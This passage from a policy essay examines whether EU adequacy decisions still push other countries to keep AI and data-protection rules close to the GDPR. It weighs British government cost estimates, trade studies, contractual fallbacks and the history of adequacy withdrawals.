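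The same minimum applies to other countries. In both Schrems cases, the CJEU compared American protection with EU data law read in the light of the Charter. A country that matched a loosened GDPR could therefore still lose its adequacy decision if the loosened rule fell below the Charter. A challenger could use this argument against Japan's exemption, which allows people's medical records to be shared without their consent or any weighing of their interests. Japan could answer that its parliament weighed those interests when it wrote the exemption's conditions, and the Charter does allow legislators to create a legal basis other than consent. The outcome would depend on whether the judges found those conditions proportionate.

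The Charter protects some AI rules better than others. It covers purpose limits, access to one's data and independent authorities, but does not mention automated decisions or the right to object. If the EU abolished Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, judges would have to derive a replacement from the rights to private life, non-discrimination and an effective remedy. Enforcing the Charter in court is also slow. The Data Retention Directive was eight years old when the CJEU annulled it, and after a delay that long, a model trained under an invalid law would already have been in use for years.

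### Is the EU's influence fading?

Recent events support the view that the EU is losing its influence over other countries' data law. Britain abolished its ban on automated decisions and kept its adequacy status. Japan and South Korea passed exceptions for AI training in the summer of 2026, and no EU body publicly objected. EU governments then voted for an AI clause of their own, which makes it harder for the Commission to argue that the Japanese and South Korean exceptions go too far.

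The Korean bills and the Japanese cabinet's request for a reform both came months before the Commission published the Omnibus, so the EU did not set the direction on training data. All three acted because they wanted to attract AI developers.

One reply is that countries still want EU adequacy status. Brazil obtained it in 2026, and Kenya is seeking it. A less demanding GDPR might attract more applicants, because governments that want to promote AI would have less to give up. Adequacy is popular, but it could become more popular because it demands less of the countries that seek it.

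The Omnibus changes little in the areas where adequacy has had the clearest effects: American surveillance, New Zealand's duty to notify people and, less certainly, the strength of Brazil's regulator. None of the reported changes would weaken the EU's expectations on surveillance or regulators' independence, both of which the Charter protects. The claim that the EU's influence is fading is therefore convincing for AI training but much less so for data protection as a whole.

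Even on training, the EU may keep some influence, though toward looser rules. Kenya and other countries that copied the GDPR closely would have stricter laws than the EU after the Omnibus, and their AI companies could ask for the same relief as European ones.

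## What losing adequacy would cost, and how likely it is

Adequacy gives other countries a reason to keep their AI rules close to the EU's only if losing it would hurt them and could realistically happen. The British government has estimated the cost to the UK at about £2 billion over ten years, which is small for an economy of that size, though a trade study suggests larger effects. The Commission has never withdrawn an adequacy decision, but the CJEU has annulled two, both over surveillance. Losing adequacy over AI rules would be easier to repair than losing it over surveillance, because companies could restore most of the missing protection by contract.

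### The British estimates

The most detailed estimates are British, because Brexit made the country consider what it might lose. *The cost of data inadequacy* (2020), by researchers at the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, and University College London, draws on interviews with more than sixty lawyers, data protection officers, business representatives and academics. It estimates that contracts and other compliance work would cost the average affected micro business £3,000, a small business £10,000, a medium one £19,555 and a large one £162,790, for a total of between £1 billion and £1.6 billion across all affected firms. It also predicts less trade and investment, more GDPR fines and some companies moving staff abroad, without putting a figure on these, but describes the prospect as "far from economic armageddon".

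The government's estimate appears in its impact assessment of the 2025 reform, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024). The department (DSIT) modelled the choice that each exporter would face:

1. Without adequacy, a British firm that receives personal data from the EU has to sign standard contractual clauses, unless it already has them. DSIT assumed that 14% of firms do.
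2. The firm's European partner bears part of the cost, from 25% if the British firm is a sole trader to 50% if it is large.
3. The firm compares its own share with five years of profit from exports to the EU, at an assumed margin of 9.4%.
4. If the clauses cost more than that profit, the firm stops exporting to the EU. Otherwise it pays and carries on.

For example, a firm with a £3,000 bill would stop exporting to the EU if it sold less than about £6,400 a year there. DSIT's central estimate was a one-off cost of £410 million for the clauses (range £190–460 million) and £240 million a year in lost exports (£210–420 million), or about £2 billion over ten years. DSIT then ran the model 50,000 times with randomly varied assumptions. On average, about 5,000 firms stopped exporting and 95,000 paid for the clauses.

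The export figure of £240 million a year is less reliable than it looks. Goods account for £200 million of it, a number DSIT took from an older analysis of customs records that it could no longer update. Services account for only £40 million, although they depend most on personal data. The model also omits supply chains, public services, police data and the costs to European firms.

Other choices push the estimate up. DSIT assumed that every firm would obey the law from the first day, and it counted all lost export revenue as a cost, although a firm that stops exporting can use its staff for other work. Many firms may also have standard contractual clauses in place already. In a 2024 government survey of businesses that exchange personal data only with Europe, 41% said they used these clauses and 20% said they used adequacy.

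### What trade data suggest

The economists Ferracane, Hoekman, van der Marel and Santi found that digital trade rose by up to 14% for countries that gained adequacy, equivalent to a cut of up to 9% in trade costs. Their results appear in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that technology companies support. Countries with adequacy also traded more with one another, which ITIF calls a "club effect". A plausible reason is that countries tend to recognise places the EU has already recognised, as Britain did with South Korea.

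The highest estimate, applied to Britain, gives a far larger loss than the model from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Written Evidence (DAT0013)*, sent to a House of Lords committee in May 2024, puts Britain's data-enabled trade with the EU at £161 billion in 2022. If losing adequacy reversed a 14% gain, that trade would shrink by about 12%, or £20 billion a year. This is about eighty times DSIT's figure for lost exports, though the £161 billion also includes imports.

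There are good reasons to doubt the larger number. It uses the top of the range, and the study's definition of digital trade may not match the government's. Few countries have gained adequacy, and several of them, such as Guernsey and the Faroe Islands, are tiny. The Commission also prefers to talk to countries with which the EU already has strong commercial ties, so growing trade may be partly a cause of adequacy rather than a result of it. Finally, a firm that has spent years building a European customer base would probably sign a contract rather than give it up. Britain would probably lose well over £240 million a year but far less than £20 billion.

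### An illustration of the risk Britain took

DSIT called the loss of adequacy "highly unlikely" but gave no probability. HR Policy Global, an employers' association, had criticised the 2022 version of the assessment for asserting without explanation that Britain would keep its status. Ministers needed to compare the reform's benefit with the cost of losing adequacy multiplied by the chance that the reform would cause the loss.

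DSIT valued the whole Act at £10.6 billion over ten years, but that total is misleading here because £8.9 billion of it comes from a digital map of underground pipes and cables and from digital identity schemes, which have little to do with adequacy. The data protection reforms account for £1.2 billion.

The AI reforms account for very little of that. DSIT estimated that 835,000 businesses use AI with personal data and that 13% of them find the regulator's guidance unclear. Those firms spend about £139 million a year on legal advice, at £1,278 each. DSIT assumed that a fifth of this spending concerned matters the reform would clarify, and that firms would save a quarter of that fifth. The saving would be £7 million a year, or roughly £60 million over ten years after discounting.

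The Act would be worth £2.2 billion less if the EU revoked adequacy in the first year. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration, and the sums are rounded.

| Extra risk of losing adequacy because of the reform | Expected cost | Data protection reforms minus that cost | AI savings minus that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £20m | +£1,200m | +£40m |
| 5% | £110m | +£1,110m | −£50m |
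| 10% | £220m | +£1,000m | −£160m |
| 25% | £550m | +£670m | −£490m |
| 50% | £1,100m | +£120m | −£1,040m |

On these figures, the data protection reforms are worth having unless they raise the risk of losing adequacy by more than about 56 percentage points. For the AI reforms alone, the threshold is about 3 points. The government had expected the AI parts of its earlier bill to raise output by £5.6 million a year, and including that sum raises the threshold only to about 5 points.

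A minister who believed these numbers would have had little reason to risk adequacy over automated decisions. The government lifted the ban anyway, so it either thought the Commission would not object or valued the change for reasons the assessment did not capture. Both explanations are plausible. The threshold for the whole data protection package also depends on the cost estimate. If losing adequacy cost ten times as much as DSIT assumed, the threshold would fall to about 6 points.

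### Contracts as a fallback

Without an adequacy decision, most exporters would rely on standard contractual clauses, which work on a large scale. DSIT estimated that about 81,500 British businesses already use such contracts to send personal data to countries outside the EU, at a cost of £471 million a year.

How well a contract can replace an adequacy decision depends on why the country lost it. Laws that loosen AI rules usually allow companies to do something without requiring it, so a company can promise in a contract not to do it. But a contract can't override a surveillance law's orders to companies, as the CJEU recognised in Schrems II.

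The Commission's 2021 standard clauses already cover automated decisions. Where both companies decide for themselves how to use the data, the recipient promises not to make significant decisions by software alone, unless the person explicitly consents or the recipient's national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Even then, the recipient must explain the logic behind the decision and let the person contest it and have a human review it. The person can enforce these promises in a European court.

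The same clauses let the recipient use the data only for the purpose of the transfer, with narrow exceptions such as consent. Suppose the German subsidiary of the Korean carmaker sends its brake footage to headquarters in Seoul under the clauses. The Korean regulator could still approve using that footage to train a delivery robot, but headquarters would break its contract by doing so.

In some countries, a European would have stronger rights on paper under the standard contractual clauses than under adequacy. A company in Brazil, New Zealand or Canada that receives data under the clauses must provide human review that national privacy law does not guarantee. If the Commission withdrew adequacy because a country had weak rules on automated decisions, exporters could therefore fill much of the gap by signing the existing clauses.

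Contracts can only partly replace an adequacy decision. A contract binds only the companies that sign it and cannot make a regulator independent, and a rejected job applicant has to know about it before she can use it. Contracts between companies also don't cover the police, who would need other legal arrangements to receive data from EU forces. The British government told the House of Lords that losing the separate decision on police data would make it harder to prevent crime and bring offenders to justice.

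### What failure of the fallback costs

Two fines by the Irish data protection authority show what can happen when contracts cannot adequately protect data sent abroad. After the CJEU annulled Privacy Shield in 2020, Meta kept sending Facebook users' data to the United States under standard contractual clauses, with extra protective measures. In May 2023 the Irish authority found that these did not make up for the weaknesses the court had identified in American law. It fined Meta €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend the transfers. The Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework that July, before the deadline, and Meta switched to it.

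TikTok could not rely on an adequacy decision, because China has none. Staff in China could read European users' data remotely, and TikTok used standard contractual clauses to make this lawful. In May 2025 the Irish authority found that TikTok had not shown that the data had protection there essentially equivalent to the EU's, given Chinese laws such as those on counter-terrorism and espionage. It fined TikTok €530 million, €485 million of it for the transfers and the rest for failing to inform users properly. It also told TikTok to stop the transfers if it did not comply within six months.

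At DSIT's exchange rate, each of these fines was larger than £410 million, DSIT's central estimate of what the clauses would cost all British business. DSIT assumes that a firm can sign the clauses and keep transferring data. Its model therefore fits a loss of adequacy over AI rules reasonably well, but greatly understates the cost of a loss over surveillance, because a regulator might then order the data flow to stop.

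Large fines are still a poor guide to what most companies would face. Thousands of firms used standard contractual clauses for transfers to the United States between 2020 and 2023, and the Irish data protection authority pursued one of the largest of them. Both cases were about government access to data, not automated decisions or AI training.

### How often countries lose adequacy

By May 2024 the Commission had never revoked or suspended an adequacy decision, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the list of adequate countries has only grown since then. Apart from the United States, fifteen countries and territories have held the status, for a total of about 235 years. If each had faced a 1.3% risk of withdrawal per year, there would have been only about a 5% chance of no withdrawals in that time. That suggests the annual risk is below 1.3%, or below about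 12% over ten years.

This is a rough upper limit. The Commission rarely looked at most of these countries before its 2024 review, and few had done much to provoke it. British officials also told the Lords that their law would remain among the closest in the world to the EU's, so withdrawing Britain's adequacy status would cast doubt on every other country's. But a government that wanted to break with European rules would face a much higher risk than average.

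The American record is very different. The three American decisions have been in force for about 22 years in all, and the CJEU has annulled two of them, which is roughly one every eleven years. Several things make the court more dangerous to a country than the Commission:

- **Who starts the case.** The Commission chooses whether to act against a partner. One determined individual can bring a case to the court.
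- **What the decision-maker may consider.** The Commission can take account of trade and diplomacy, at least in its timing. The judges look only at the law.
- **Whether there is a warning.** The Commission has to talk to the country and can withdraw only part of a decision. The court annulled Privacy Shield with immediate effect and gave companies no time to adjust.

A country can regain adequacy, however. Companies waited nine months for Privacy Shield after the first annulment and three years for the Data Privacy Framework after the second. DSIT assumed a ten-year loss in its £2 billion estimate. A three-year gap would cost about £1.1 billion on the same figures.

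Courts are unlikely to annul an adequacy decision over AI rules at present, since Latombe's appeal does not cover automated decisions. A stronger case might come from a European whose medical records a foreign company had used without consent to train AI, but nobody has brought one.

### Political and uneven assessments

A country's chances also depend on its relationship with the EU. In 2017 the Commission said that, when choosing countries for adequacy talks, it would consider commercial ties, how much data flows there from the EU, whether the country was a model for its region, and the overall political relationship. The legal test for granting adequacy, however, is the same for every country.

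*EU adequacy assessments* (2025), an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, compares successful and unsuccessful assessments and concludes that trade considerations led the Commission to adopt some decisions that fell short of EU standards. The criteria have since become stricter, but their application "remains inconsistent".

For example, in 2001 the EU's data protection authorities said that companies in Canada should send European data on to other countries only with a contract or similar safeguard. Canadian law still did not clearly require this when the Commission confirmed Canada's adequacy status in 2024. The chair of the EDPB later wrote to the Commission that its reports had not covered every criterion for every country.

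This inconsistency lowers the risk for large trading partners, which can expect the Commission to look for reasons to keep them on the list. It also makes the minimum standard unclear. A smaller country could not be sure that the Commission would treat it as leniently as it treated South Korea, so a cautious government may keep its AI policy closer to the GDPR than the Commission would require.

### Does the threat work without being used?

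Some would say that the absence of withdrawals proves nothing, because governments change course before the Commission has to act. Japan's extra rules for European data and New Zealand's duty to notify people both support this view. The British government also told the Lords that it had held technical discussions with the Commission since publishing its 2021 consultation, to make sure the Commission understood the reforms and their safeguards. Officials who talk to the Commission for four years while writing a law will learn what it accepts, and may never draft provisions it would reject.

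There would also be no withdrawals if the threat were empty. We can tell an empty threat from an effective one only when a government does something the EU might dislike. Britain, Japan and South Korea have all done so on AI, and none has lost its status, although the Commission has yet to judge how the Japanese and Korean exceptions work in practice. The argument that governments adjust their policies in advance to keep adequacy is therefore strongest for surveillance, where the CJEU has twice struck down adequacy decisions, and weakest for automated decisions.

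### The cost to poorer countries

ITIF argues that adequacy does most harm to countries that want it and cannot get it, rather than to those that might lose it, and calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It says a poor country with little bargaining power copies the GDPR in the hope of easier trade, pays for a regulator and for companies' compliance, and then waits for a decision. When ITIF was writing, India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa all had laws modelled on the GDPR, but none had adequacy. The EU had supported Kenya's bill and later held it up as a model. Argentina and Uruguay were the only countries in the Global South with an adequacy decision.

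ITIF's industry support gives it a reason to prefer lighter rules, but part of its case is sound. Only the Commission decides on adequacy, the countries concerned have no vote on the GDPR, and an independent regulator costs proportionally more in a poor country than in a rich one. The 2017 criteria also favour countries that already trade heavily with the EU.

ITIF's economic evidence is much weaker. It cites a study which found that data restrictions cut South Africa's output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. Those figures cannot measure the cost of copying the GDPR, because the GDPR applied only from May 2018, the main provisions of South Africa's data protection law took effect in 2020, and Indonesia passed its general law in 2022. ITIF also blames the GDPR for laws that force companies to store data in the country where they collect it. The GDPR makes it harder to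 export data, but it does not require local storage, and an adequacy decision removes most of the difficulty.

Some of ITIF's argument is also out of date, since Brazil now has adequacy. Kenya is negotiating for it, but passed its data protection law years before the talks began, so the prospect of adequacy was probably not the only reason for the law. ITIF also counts the costs of data protection but not what Kenyans or Brazilians gain from being able to correct a file or challenge a refusal.

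If adequacy really raises digital trade by as much as 14%, the obvious way to help poorer countries is for the Commission to assess more of them, faster and by clearer criteria. ITIF instead advises these countries to reject wholesale copies of EU rules on data and AI and to develop their own with their neighbours. They can follow that advice on AI legislation without hurting their chances of an adequacy decision, because adequacy does not require copying the AI Act. If they also follow it on data protection law, they could lose the trade that ITIF wants them to have.
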